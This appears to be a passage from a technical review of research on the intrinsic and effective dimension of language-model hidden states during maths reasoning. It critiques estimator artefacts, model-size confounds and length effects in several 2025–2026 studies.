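If they shuffled the recorded hidden states, neither number could have changed. TLE, like the other estimators, ignores the order of the points, and $V$ depends on $ZZ^\top$, a sum over tokens that is the same in any order. This follows from their formulas, though they do not mention it. Shuffling recorded states could reveal a bug in the code or serve as a control for a measure that does depend on order, such as path length, but it can't show whether low dimension depends on reasoning.

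They may instead have shuffled the words of each response and run the model on the result, which gives new hidden states. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) did this with passages of ordinary text in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*. They cut each 1,024-token passage into blocks and rearranged the blocks. Smaller blocks led to a higher peak in dimension. TLE with 20 neighbours gave the same result as GRIDE and a third estimator. In a separate test on Wikipedia text, replacing 10% of the words with random ones also raised the dimension.

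Cheng and colleagues found the opposite, with lower dimension for shuffled text, but each of their point clouds contained the last tokens of many different passages. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that the tokens of one coherent passage share a subject, which keeps their hidden states similar, and that shuffling destroys this similarity. Last tokens from different passages already have little in common, and shuffling removes some of the meaning that made them differ.

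Coherent text gives more compact token clouds than scrambled text, which fits part of Ma and colleagues' interpretation. But the texts involved no task, and the effect comes from coherence in general.

Ma and colleagues also recomputed everything on truncated trajectories to confirm that unusually long responses were not responsible for the low dimension. If they were not, the truncated trajectories should have reproduced the compact manifolds. Ma and colleagues report that the controls did not reproduce them. If that includes the truncated trajectories, the result counts against the claim.

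### When the neighbours are adjacent tokens

The 20 nearest neighbours of a hidden state might be those of the ten tokens before it and the ten after. TLE would then measure how quickly the hidden states drift along the response, regardless of how many directions they can move in.

The random walk shows how large this effect can be. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the distance between two points $s$ steps apart is proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. Doubling the radius around a point therefore includes four times as many neighbours, as it would on a flat sheet. An estimator that uses many neighbours will return a dimension of about two, although every step goes in a new direction.

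The table gives approximate theoretical estimates, not measurements on a language model, for walks with different amounts of memory. Each walk has 1,000 hidden states that vary equally in 3,584 directions. The estimates use the MLE with 20 neighbours, which is simpler to calculate than TLE.

| Correlation between consecutive states | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent points) | about 250 |
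| 0.5 | about 18 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 1 (free random walk) | 2.4 |

A similar calculation for TLE also gives a value between 2 and 3 for the free random walk. The earlier calculation for TwoNN gave about 75 for a long walk of this kind, so using 20 neighbours instead of 2 can change the estimate by a factor of thirty on the same trajectory.

Hidden states that changed gradually from token to token would therefore produce a value below ten, even if they used thousands of directions. Real hidden states do depend heavily on earlier tokens. In ordinary text, the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of a hidden state's variance, according to *Priors in Time* (2025).

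Activations also stay similar over longer stretches of text in deeper layers, which is another possible explanation for the fall in dimension across layers. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, found this in Gemma 2 9B and in a small transformer trained on artificial sentences by measuring how the similarity between activations at two positions fades as the gap between them grows. In the artificial sentences, where the hidden structure is known, the similarity fades more slowly in later layers because they represent variables that govern longer stretches, while early layers represent single tokens and pairs. In real text, features in deeper layers stay active for longer, and deleting the persistent features reduced the similarity.

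Some of this persistence would not affect TLE. A feature that stays constant throughout a response, such as its subject, shifts every hidden state by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged. Only features that last for part of the response and then change can make the hidden states of nearby tokens nearest neighbours. A hidden state also depends heavily on the current token, so the nearest neighbour of a state at the word "the" may be the state at another "the" hundreds of tokens earlier. Both studies used ordinary text, so the size of the effect in long reasoning responses is unknown.

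To test this, one could easily count how many of each point's 20 neighbours lie within ten positions of it, then repeat the estimate with a Theiler window. Ma and colleagues report neither check. If few of the neighbours were adjacent tokens, this objection would not apply, and an estimate below ten would probably be close to the true intrinsic dimension, because nearest-neighbour estimators are fairly accurate for independent points in so few dimensions.

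### Ordinary text gives similar numbers

Token clouds of around ten dimensions also occur when a model is not solving a problem, which weakens the claim that low dimension is specific to reasoning. Viswanathan and colleagues measured 2,244 passages from the Pile in four models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The token cloud of a single passage had around ten dimensions, compared with about 40 for clouds of last tokens from different passages. The models were only reading, but a transformer computes the same hidden state for a token, apart from rounding, whether it wrote the preceding text or received it.

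Ma and colleagues tried prompts with little cognitive content as a control, and report that these did not produce the same compact manifolds. Without figures, we can't tell how large the difference was. The difference could be real, since the two studies used different models and texts, but it would have to be one of degree.

Generated responses might have low dimension partly because their text is predictable. Viswanathan and colleagues found that the dimension of a passage rises with its average surprisal, a measure of how improbable each token was under the model. In Meta's OPT 6.7B, the rank correlation was about 0.7. They attribute the link to the network's final hidden states. If these states vary in few ways, so do the next-token scores, and the researchers show in a simplified case that this goes with more confident predictions.

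Text that a model generates at a temperature of 0.7 should have lower surprisal under that model than human writing does, so we would expect generated responses to have a lower dimension than the passages from the Pile, regardless of their subject. A direct test would compare reasoning responses with stories or descriptions by the same model, matched for length and surprisal.

### Do vocabulary embeddings fill the space?

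The contrast between $D_{\text{world}}$ and $D_{\text{stim}}$ is meant to show that a model has many dimensions available but uses few. However, the finding that the dimension of vocabulary embeddings is close to that of the ambient space is surprising, because other researchers have measured far lower values with nearest-neighbour methods.

In *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025) applied the MLE with five neighbours to the Pythia models. The estimates ranged from 25 to 122, although the embeddings have up to 5,120 coordinates. As a baseline, they drew 100,000 random points that varied equally in all directions of a 300-dimensional space, and the estimate was only 130. A nearest-neighbour method may therefore underestimate the dimension of a space even when the points fill it.

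*A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) includes Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Ma and colleagues also tested. The model's embeddings have 896 coordinates, and their estimated dimension was 16 with TwoNN and 20 with the five-neighbour MLE. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) also found low dimensions using PCA, a linear method, on each token's 1,200 nearest neighbours.

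Three features of the measurement could produce much higher numbers, though none of them is known to have affected Ma and colleagues:

- **Short embeddings.** Many vocabularies contain a group of unusually short vectors near the origin. Most other tokens are closer to this group than to one another, and nearly equally far from all its members, which a nearest-neighbour method takes for high dimension. For Qwen3.8-27B, Quemy got 754 with the MLE, but only 34 after rescaling all the vectors to the same length.
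- **Averaging.** Ma and colleagues take the arithmetic mean of the local estimates, where the pooled maximum-likelihood estimate is the harmonic mean, as *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) points out. In GPT-2, Quemy found a median local estimate of 52, but 22% of tokens were above 300, enough to push the arithmetic mean above 66 by themselves.
- **Subsampling.** For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, TwoNN gave 15 on the whole vocabulary but typically about 330 on 1,000 randomly chosen tokens. An estimate from a sample of the vocabulary could therefore be far too high.

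Arithmetic averaging can't explain the low values for the trajectories, because it always gives at least as high a result as harmonic averaging.

Even with perfect estimates, the vocabulary and the trajectory would not be comparable samples. A Qwen2.5 vocabulary has about 150,000 vectors, one per token however rare, including tokens from names, code and dozens of languages. A trajectory has at most 15,000 vectors, all from one text on one subject, with common words repeated many times. We would expect the trajectory to vary less even if the layers in between did nothing. A fairer baseline would use the same model's final hidden states, with one token taken from each of many responses. The fall in dimension across layers is better evidence that processing changes the dimension, because the tokens are the same at every layer.

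The experiment with 13 question types has a separate problem. According to their methods section, Ma and colleagues estimate $D_{\text{stim}}$ for each response and then combine the results. If they average them, adding new kinds of question would not necessarily raise the value. The growth they report would make sense if they had pooled hidden states from different responses, or if the later question types happened to produce higher-dimensional responses. If they pooled hidden states, the growth would partly measure how far apart the subjects are.

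### Does the score follow model size?

Larger models usually do better on benchmarks, so any quantity that grows with size will correlate with benchmark scores. $H$ contains the model's width, $d$, in at least two places. The formula for $V$ multiplies each variance by $d$, and if $D_{\text{world}}$ is close to the ambient dimension, $\log(D_{\text{world}})$ is close to $\log d$.

A calculation that isn't in the paper gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose two models have the same $D_{\text{stim}}$ and write 500-token responses whose hidden states are independent, with a variance of 1 on every coordinate.

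| | Width 896 (as in Qwen2.5-0.5B) | Width 8,192 (as in Qwen2.5-72B) |
|---|---|---|
| $V$ | about 1,750 | about 2,940 |
| $\log(D_{\text{world}})$, if equal to $\log d$ | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Product of the two | about 11,900 | about 26,500 |

The wider model scores more than twice as high, although the two differ only in their number of coordinates. For the narrower model to match that score, its $D_{\text{stim}}$ would have to be eight dimensions lower, which is most of the range when typical values are below ten. Real hidden states aren't independent, so the actual effect may be larger or smaller.

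$V$ also depends on scale. Doubling the length of every hidden state in a trajectory would leave the intrinsic dimension unchanged but raise $V$ by up to 0.69 for each direction in use, or by nearly 350 for a 500-token response. Activations in some models grow with depth, as *Model Internal Sleuthing* found for Llama-3-8B, so some of the rise in $V$ across layers could come from longer vectors rather than more information. $V$ increases with the number of tokens too, since a longer response can spread over more directions.

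The comparisons that Ma and colleagues report do not establish whether $H$ measures anything more than model size. They compare $H$ with intrinsic dimension, with and without $V$, but do not show how well parameter count or width would have done. The rank correlations above 0.9 would be less impressive if parameter count also reached 0.9.

Comparing models of equal width would be a better test. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen both have 5,120 coordinates, as do the Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. If $H$ ranked these four correctly with responses cut to the same number of tokens, neither width nor length could explain the ranking.

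### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Ma and colleagues call their score descriptive and correlational, and do not claim that a compact trajectory causes good reasoning. They note that their benchmark prompts may not represent ordinary use, and they leave open whether other kinds of model would behave the same way.

They also acknowledge that the hidden state of the newest token is only a proxy for the model's computation. Attention blocks can read from earlier positions, so a variable used at step 40 may be stored at the position of step 3 and barely affect the newest hidden state. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026), which applies methods from chaos theory to the same kind of trajectory, treats the hidden states of the whole context as the state of the system but analyses the newest one for convenience. A low dimension for the newest state alone therefore doesn't limit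 how many variables the model tracks.

Jaca and colleagues report fractal structure in these trajectories, most clearly in the last layers. The path of a random walk is also a fractal, so this finding does not settle how to interpret the low dimensions.

Nobody seems to have replied directly to Ma and colleagues or replicated their measurements yet. They plan to release their code and the figures for each model when the paper is published, which would let others count the adjacent neighbours and compare $H$ with model size.

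## Middle layers and successive steps in worked maths solutions

Ma and colleagues reduced each response to one number per layer, so their results cannot show whether a trajectory widens or narrows as the solution goes on. Two other groups came closer to answering this in 2026. One compared layers during the first tokens of maths solutions and found the lowest dimension in the intermediate layers. The other compared positions in the text and found that the dimension hardly changed.

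### A dip in the middle layers

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* proposes that layers near the start and end of the network mostly preserve and pass along information about the input, while the middle layers turn it into abstract rules that no longer depend on particular words. If so, hidden states in the middle layers should vary along fewer dimensions, because differences in wording would affect them less.

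To check this, the researchers tested five models: Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B, and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B. They gave each model 50 GSM8K problems and let it write at most 30 tokens of each solution, always choosing the most likely next token. At each layer, they pooled the hidden states used to predict each token and applied the MLE with 20 neighbours, combining the local estimates with the harmonic mean.

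In all five models, the estimated dimension dipped partway through the network. The low region was broader in the largest Qwen3 model than in the smaller ones, and Gemma had no single sharp minimum. The researchers show these profiles as curves without stating values, and base their argument only on the curves' shape.

They link the dip to abstract rules through a second experiment, on short word sequences that follow patterns such as ABBA. One vocabulary gives "cat dog dog cat", and another, with no words in common, gives "oil pig pig oil". For each layer, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise the pattern in one vocabulary from the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other. Accuracy rose at roughly the depths where the dimension dipped, while a similar classifier became worse at identifying the last visible word. In Gemma, the researchers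 also removed attention heads and tracked accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy fell fastest when they first removed the heads that, by a separate measure, did most to combine information. These heads were most common away from the outermost layers.

These results support a special role for the middle layers but link that role only loosely to dimension. The dip in dimension was measured on maths solutions and the pattern test used word sequences, so the two results share only the layer depth at which they occur. The word classifier used what each layer adds to the hidden state, which could still carry information about the word from earlier layers. The researchers also did not report how removing attention heads changed the dimension.

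### What 30 tokens per problem can show

A sentence such as "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May" takes up about half of the 30 tokens. The profile therefore covers the start of each solution and leaves out most later calculations, checks and final answers. Because it pools all 30 positions, it also cannot show whether the dimension changes across them.

Pooling 50 problems creates another difficulty, because a state's nearest neighbours may change with depth. In early layers, a token's neighbours are probably copies of the same word in other solutions. In the middle layers, the subject of the problem may matter more, as Doimo and colleagues found for exam questions, so the neighbours may come from the same solution. In the last layers, the next token could matter most, and the neighbours could again come from different solutions. The estimate would then describe variation between problems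 in the early and late layers but variation within one solution in the middle layers, and it could dip even if neither kind of variation had shrunk. Counting how many of the 20 neighbours come from the same solution at each layer would show whether this happens.

The dip is also the opposite of the rise and fall at the last prompt token. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another rise and fall in six small models. The TwoNN estimates peaked at about 19 to 22, whether the hidden states had 768 coordinates or 2,048. In the same measurements, the MLE gave inflated values at layer 0, before the first attention block. An inflated early value would exaggerate the drop into the middle layers but could not explain a rise after them.

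### The same dimension at every position

In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) ran Qwen3-32B on 4,407 human-written GSM8K solutions of at least 100 tokens. At each position, they took the model's log-probabilities for every possible next token and counted the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance. Their description implies that they analysed each position separately, with one vector per problem.

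The number of dimensions stayed roughly constant as the solutions grew. It was also similar when the researchers told the model to output only the answer and measured at the first token it generated. Four other methods also gave flat curves: MLE, TwoNN, Isomap (which measures distances along a surface instead of straight through space), and kernel PCA (which looks for curved directions of variation). For ordinary prose, the researchers used 3,045 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and treated the first 67 tokens of each as the prompt. They plot all these dimensions but do not give their numerical values.

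This design avoids two problems with trajectories because the number of points does not grow with the text and the points come from separate solutions.

However, the cloud shows how many ways the problems differ at one position, not how many directions a solution moves through. If the problems differed in 50 directions at every position, the curve would be flat at 50 whether those directions stayed the same or were all new at each token. In the second case, 100 positions would together span 5,000 directions. The same position may also fall in the first calculation of one solution and the third of another, so a change tied to a particular step would average out.

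The choice of vectors also affects the linear count. When a model becomes more confident in one token, the log-probabilities of nearly all the others fall together. This shared movement lies along a single direction and could hold much of the variance, which would lower the count. The 80% threshold lowers it further. For the earlier spectrum, with one eigenvalue of 100 and one hundred eigenvalues of 1, it takes 61 components to reach 80% of the variance and 91 to reach 95%.

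The model's uncertainty differed far more than the dimension of its activations. Average next-token entropy was about ten times lower for GSM8K solutions than for WikiText, but about the same for direct answers as for WikiText. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought helps by leaving fewer plausible options at each step, while the dimension stays the same. Some of the low entropy may be due to the model's familiarity with the solutions, since most of them must come from GSM8K's public training set (the test set has only 1,319 problems). The constant dimension does not contradict Prasad and colleagues, whose "intrinsic dimensionality" counts trainable parameters.

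### Why the theory needs a constant dimension

Nadgir and colleagues treat answering a question as a choice among $m$ options by a model that has learned from $D$ examples, where the inputs fill a region of $d$ dimensions. They assume that the model's predicted probabilities change smoothly, at a rate of at most $K$. The error on a new input is then at most $K$ times its distance to the nearest training example with the same answer. Each answer has $D/m$ examples, so this distance shrinks as $(D/m)^{-1/d}$, by the same link between volume and distance that TwoNN uses. More options also push the regions for different answers closer together, to about $m^{-1/d}$ apart, so $K$ must grow at least as fast as $m^{1/d}$. If it grows no faster than that, the two effects multiply to give

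$$\text{error} \le c\, m^{2/d} D^{-1/d},$$

where $c$ is a constant.

A chain of thought replaces one choice among $N$ answers with a series of choices among $m_1, m_2, \dots, m_n$ options, whose product is $N$. The chance of a mistake anywhere is at most the sum of the chances at each step. If $d$ is the same throughout, the factor $cD^{-1/d}$ is common to all the steps and to the direct answer, so we only have to compare

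$$\sum_{k=1}^n m_k^{2/d} \quad\text{with}\quad N^{2/d}.$$

For example, take 4,096 possible answers and four dimensions:

| Options per step | Steps | Error bound, without the common factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 | 64 |
| 64 | 2 | 16 |
| 16 | 3 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 17 |

The best number of options per step is $e^{d/2}$, or about 7.4 here. Splitting the problem more finely raises the bound again, so the theory explains why very long reasoning can hurt.

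Nadgir and colleagues need the flat curves because the comparison fails if the dimension rises along the way. With $10^{12}$ training examples, a step with eight options has a bound of $0.003c$ in four dimensions but $0.053c$ in eight. One step in eight dimensions would raise the four-step chain's total to $0.062c$, barely below the $0.064c$ for answering directly.

The theory also works only if the dimension is small, which Nadgir and colleagues do not emphasise. Two equal steps give $2\sqrt{N^{2/d}}$, which is less than $N^{2/d}$ only when $N$ is greater than $2^d$, and longer chains need even more answers. With ten dimensions, a chain of thought lowers the bound only for problems with more than about a thousand plausible answers. The threshold rises to about a million with 20 dimensions and $10^{60}$ with 200. The theory therefore depends heavily on whether the true dimension is below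 ten or above two hundred. Nadgir and colleagues use two or three dimensions in their illustrations.

The relevant figure is an intrinsic dimension, because it describes how quickly the nearest example gets closer as data accumulate. MLE and TwoNN estimate this quantity, but the 80% PCA count does not. Even a good geometric estimate may not match the dimension in the error formula. In a test on images, Nadgir and colleagues inferred a dimension of 6.45 from how error grew with the number of classes, while an earlier geometric estimate they cite was 15 ± 5. They expect this calculation to be harder for a language model, because pretraining does not isolate a single task.

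They also varied the instructions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to make its answers shorter or longer. On GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, the error was lowest at intermediate lengths. This fits the theory, but they do not regard it as definitive. A simpler account, in which using more steps makes each one easier but adds more chances of error, predicts the same curve without involving dimension.

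### Does the dimension grow with context?

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, base their theory on the opposite assumption, that the dimension grows with the length of the context. They cut at least 10,000 web passages to a fixed length, took the final-layer hidden state at each passage's last token, and repeated this for different lengths. In Llama 3.1 8B and two other models, the hidden states had higher entropy for longer contexts, meaning that they were more widely spread. But hidden states can spread more widely without varying in any new direction.

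The two assumptions may also describe different stretches of text. Shi and colleagues found that the benefit of extra context shrinks as the context gets longer, and that entropy rises in step with this benefit, so most of the growth should come early. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports such an early rise in Pythia-1B on an encyclopedia article. Correlation dimension measures how quickly the number of pairs of points within a given distance grows with that distance. The estimate rose from about 3 to about 8 as the context grew to 32 tokens, then settled near 6.5. A GSM8K question is usually longer than 32 tokens, and the curves of Nadgir and colleagues start only after the question, so they would not show an early rise.

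### Following a single solution

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, recorded final-layer states while Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B wrote solutions of up to 512 tokens to 7,473 GSM8K problems. Anderson computed the headline dimensions from the last prompt token of each problem, so they do not describe the solutions themselves. They also varied widely by method. The MLE with ten neighbours gave between 15 and 25 dimensions, while explaining 95% of the variance took 501 components. The count was exactly 501 for both models, and again for the smaller model on legal questions, which suggests that the software may have capped it.

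One of Anderson's measures does follow each solution from token to token. It is the cosine of the angle between each step, meaning the vector from one hidden state to the next, and the following step. The average was about −0.4 for both models and every subject, which Anderson interprets as an oscillation built into transformers. But independent random points would give −0.5, because each point is added in one step and subtracted in the next. A free random walk would give 0. For the walk with memory described earlier, the cosine is $-(1-r)/2$, so −0.4 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.2 between consecutive states.

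Final-layer states in these models therefore seem to jump between tokens more than they drift. If the models Ma and colleagues studied behave similarly, a pure random walk becomes a less likely explanation for the low dimensions they found. There could still be a slow drift underneath the jumps, since it would hardly affect the cosine.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, measured the growing response itself. They took all final-layer states from the start of a response up to a given token, computed a linear count, and repeated the calculation at regular intervals as the response grew. Their count, the effective rank, uses each singular value's share $p_j$ of the total:

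$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\Bigr).$$

It gives small directions a lot of weight. For the earlier spectrum with a PR of about 4, the effective rank is about 89.

Huang and colleagues used this measure while training Qwen and Llama models on about 8,000 of the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Incorrect responses often had a higher effective rank than correct ones, and their rank rose more steeply above its earlier average. The researchers suggest that these responses spread into unproductive directions. However, like other linear counts, the effective rank tends to rise as a response gets longer. Measuring it over a fixed-length window that moves along the response would remove this effect. Both models improved during training, but the effective rank of responses rose in Qwen and fell in Llama.

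## Higher effective dimension on harder maths problems

A hard competition problem usually takes more steps to solve than an easy one and draws on more techniques. If a model's activations reflect this, its hidden states should spread over more directions on the hard problem. Masoomi and colleagues tested this with $d_{0.95}$, the number of principal components that hold 95% of a trajectory's variance. In the largest model they tested, $d_{0.95}$ averaged 155 for easy problems and 285 for hard ones.

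Both numbers are far above the "fewer than ten" dimensions that Ma and colleagues found for many trajectories, some of them from models in the same Qwen2.5 family. But Ma and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension, while $d_{0.95}$ is a linear count.

### Two groups of problems and three model sizes

Masoomi and colleagues chose 43 problems from level 1 and 43 from level 5 of MATH-500, whose difficulty labels run from 1 to 5. The problems covered all seven subjects in the collection. They prompted the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to think step by step and show their reasoning. Each model wrote three responses per problem at a temperature of 0.7, which gave 258 responses per model. Each response had a limit of 1,200 tokens.

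The researchers recorded the hidden state at every generated token. For the main analysis, they chose in advance the layer at 75% of each model's depth, which was layer 18 of 24 in the smallest model and layer 21 of 28 in the other two. They calculated the dimension of each response separately, then averaged the three responses to each problem, because three attempts at one problem are not independent evidence about difficulty.

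| Model | Correct, easy | Correct, hard | $d_{0.95}$, easy | $d_{0.95}$, hard | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 64% | 12% | 133 | 186 | 52 | 0.90 |
| 1.5B | 85% | 17% | 127 | 206 | 79 | 0.94 |
| 7B | 96% | 48% | 155 | 285 | 129 | 0.96 |

The AUROC measures how well a classifier separated hard problems from easy ones using only effective dimension at the 90%, 95% and 99% thresholds. The researchers tested the classifier on each problem after training it on the other 85. At 7B the AUROC was 0.96, meaning the classifier would rank a random hard problem above a random easy one 96% of the time. The 95% confidence interval was 0.92 to 0.99 at 7B and 0.82 to 0.97 for the smallest model. The researchers also shuffled the easy and hard labels 10,000 times, and gaps in $d_{0.95}$ as large as the real one were too rare for chance to be a plausible explanation in any of the models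 (p < 0.0001).

The gap grows with model size mainly because the count for hard problems rises. However, the counts fall as a share of the available dimensions. For hard problems, the share fell from 21% of 896 dimensions in the smallest model to 8% of 3,584 in the largest.

(The paper's abstract gives an AUROC of 0.93, and its overview diagram gives averages of about 122 and 170. These averages do not match any of the three models in the results table.)

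### What counts as hard

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) explain in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* that MATH assigns its difficulty labels within each subject. A level-5 prealgebra problem may therefore be easier than a mid-level intermediate algebra problem. The two groups probably overlap a little in real difficulty, which would tend to shrink the gap in effective dimension between them.

By contrast, the choice of levels made a difference easier to find with any measure related to difficulty, because Masoomi and colleagues compared only the easiest and hardest levels. Their results do not show whether $d_{0.95}$ rises steadily through levels 2, 3 and 4, or how well it would separate neighbouring levels.

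Hard problems also produce more wrong answers. In the smallest model, 88% of the hard responses were wrong, compared with 36% of the easy ones, so wrong answers could explain part of that model's gap in effective dimension. Huang and colleagues found that wrong responses often had a higher effective rank, a related linear count. Masoomi and colleagues point out that the 7B model solved nearly half of its hard problems and still showed the largest gap. Wrong answers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but comparing only correct responses would test this more directly, and they do not report that comparison.

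### Why a flat spectrum gives the highest count

Masoomi and colleagues also prove that, for a cloud of points in $d$ dimensions with a fixed total variance, the effective dimension is highest when the spectrum is flat, meaning that every direction has the same variance.

The proof uses little more than the descending order of the PCA spectrum. The first $k$ variances are the largest ones, so their average is at least as high as the average of all $d$. The first $k$ components must therefore hold at least a fraction $k/d$ of the total:

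$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d} \ge \frac{k}{d}.$$

In a flat spectrum, the top $k$ of $d$ components hold exactly $k/d$ of the variance, so with 100 directions it takes 95 components to reach 95%. Any other spectrum reaches 95% with the same number of components or fewer.

A second result limits the count from both sides. Let $p_1$ be the share of the variance along the strongest direction and $p_d$ the share along the weakest. Then, apart from rounding up,

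$$\frac{0.95}{p_1} \le d_{0.95} \le \frac{0.95}{p_d}.$$

If the strongest direction holds 10% of the variance, for example, it takes at least 10 components to reach 95%. The upper limit is useless for most of these trajectories. It is infinite when a response has no more tokens than the hidden state has coordinates, because the variance in the weakest direction is then zero. Responses are capped at 1,200 tokens, so this applies to every response from the 1.5B model, which has 1,536 coordinates, and from the 7B model.

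The researchers also prove that a small change in the covariance matrix can change $d_{0.95}$ only by a limited amount. The guarantee weakens as the model gets wider. At the width of the 7B model, it limits the shift in the cumulative share of variance to one percentage point only if the variance in every direction changes by less than a millionth of the total. Estimates from a few hundred tokens are far less precise than that.

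These results hold for any covariance matrix, so they aren't enough to conclude that harder problems have a higher effective dimension. We would also need a reason why a hard problem should make the spectrum flatter. Masoomi and colleagues suggest that a model explores more of its hidden dimensions on a hard problem. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain how difficulty would flatten the spectrum in a trained transformer, so for now the evidence for the link comes from the experiment.

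The proof also doesn't settle every comparison between two uneven spectra. One of the earlier examples, with one strong direction and two hundred weak ones, had a higher $d_{0.95}$ than one hundred equal directions because it had more directions. The spectra of the measured trajectories are far from flat, since a flat spectrum over all the dimensions of the 7B model would give a $d_{0.95}$ above 3,400.

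### Mostly weak directions

As a check, Masoomi and colleagues repeated the comparison using the participation ratio. Hard problems again had higher values, but the gaps were only 2.45, 4.13 and 5.37, from the smallest model to the largest. The evidence was weakest for the 0.5B model, with a p-value of 0.02.

The contrast with gaps of 52, 79 and 129 in $d_{0.95}$ suggests where in the spectrum easy and hard problems differ. Weak directions hardly affect the participation ratio but can add a lot to a threshold count such as $d_{0.95}$. Three invented spectra, chosen to match the 7B model's values of $d_{0.95}$, show what could produce both results.

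| Share of variance in five equally strong directions | Equally weak directions sharing the rest | $d_{0.95}$ | PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 166 | 155 | 19.4 |
| 50% | 311 | 285 | 19.7 |
| 45% | 308 | 285 | 24.1 |

The weak half of the variance is spread over nearly twice as many directions in the second row as in the first. This accounts for the whole gap in $d_{0.95}$ but raises the PR by only 0.3. In the third row, 5% of the total variance also moves from the strong directions to the weak ones, and the PR rises by 4.7, close to the measured gap.

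A large increase in the number of weak directions and a modest change among the strong ones would therefore fit the data. The extra components must be weak whatever the real spectra look like, because components are ordered from most variance to least, so the 156th can hold at most 1/156 of the variance, or 0.64%.

It is less clear whether the strong directions changed much in relative terms, because Masoomi and colleagues give the PR gaps without the averages for easy and hard problems. From easy to hard, $d_{0.95}$ rose by 39%, 63% and 83% in the three models. If the whole spectrum had widened in proportion, the PR would have risen by the same percentages, and the reported gaps would imply an average PR of 6.2 to 6.6 on easy problems in all three models. If the true averages are higher, the PR rose by a smaller percentage than $d_{0.95}$. The PR could also understate the difference between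 easy and hard problems if one direction dominated. If that direction held 30% of the variance, for example, the PR could not exceed about 11 in either group.

The 129 extra directions that bring the count to 285 on hard problems could come from more varied text rather than additional lines of thought. A solution that introduces more symbols, words and kinds of expression may add a little variance in a new direction for each of them. Weak directions can still matter to a model's behaviour, which one could test by removing the extra directions and checking whether accuracy on hard problems falls. Masoomi and colleagues measured the trajectories but did not intervene on them.

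Activations on harder problems are more concentrated by at least one measure. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-7B, the final-layer hidden state at the last prompt token was sparser on harder MATH-500 problems, meaning that a few coordinates accounted for more of the vector's size. This doesn't contradict the higher $d_{0.95}$, because a single vector before the response can be concentrated in a few coordinates while the hidden states during the response vary in many directions.

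### Other layers and unfinished responses

Masoomi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, because trying every layer and reporting the best one can make a weak effect look strong. They then repeated the test at about 50% and 89% of the model's depth. The AUROC changed by at most 0.01 in each model, so the result does not depend on a lucky choice of layer. All three layers process the same responses, though, so any textual difference between easy and hard responses, including length, would affect all of them.

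For the second check, the researchers recalculated the gap without the responses that reached the 1,200-token cap. These responses were more common on hard problems.

| Model | Easy responses cut off | Hard responses cut off | Gap, all responses | Gap, finished responses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 2.3% | 12.4% | 52.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.5B | 1.6% | 10.9% | 79.2 | 75.7 |
| 7B | 0% | 16.3% | 129.0 | 118.6 |

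Most of the gap remains, so unfinished responses did not cause it. But the check does not match the two groups by length, so a hard response of 1,100 tokens stays in the comparison alongside an easy one of 300. In the 7B model, removing 21 of the 129 hard responses reduced the gap by about 10 dimensions. Either a length effect or the loss of some of the hardest problems would produce this kind of drop.

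### Predicting whether an answer will be correct

Masoomi and colleagues also predicted whether a response would end in a correct answer. Their predictor uses the position, spread and speed of the trajectory along 15 principal components, not its effective dimension, so its success is little evidence of how many directions the activations occupy. It reached AUROCs of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 for the smallest, middle and largest models, using the first 20% of each response. Some of this performance may come from recognising difficult problems. Based on the accuracies above, we calculate that a predictor that knew only whether a problem was easy or hard would reach 0.78, 0.84 and 0.80.

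### The missing comparison at equal length

A longer response can have a higher $d_{0.95}$ simply because it contains more tokens, and $d_{0.95}$ cannot exceed the number of tokens. Masoomi and colleagues do not report the average lengths of their easy and hard responses. They also do not report how well token count alone would separate the two groups, which is the natural baseline for an AUROC of 0.96.

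Because of that ceiling, an average effective dimension of 285 on hard problems is possible only if the responses averaged at least about 300 tokens. For the easy problems, the minimum average length is about 164 tokens.

Actual lengths were probably well above these minimums. *When2Think* (2026), a study of how to train models to reason only as long as necessary, reports average response lengths for two of the same models on MATH-500. The 7B model averaged 342 tokens on level-1 problems and 775 on level 5, rising with each level. The 1.5B model averaged 342 and 1,037. The study used a different prompt and no 1,200-token cap, so the lengths may not match exactly. But the temperature was the same, and the 7B model's accuracy was similar, at 96% on level 1 and 54% on level 5.

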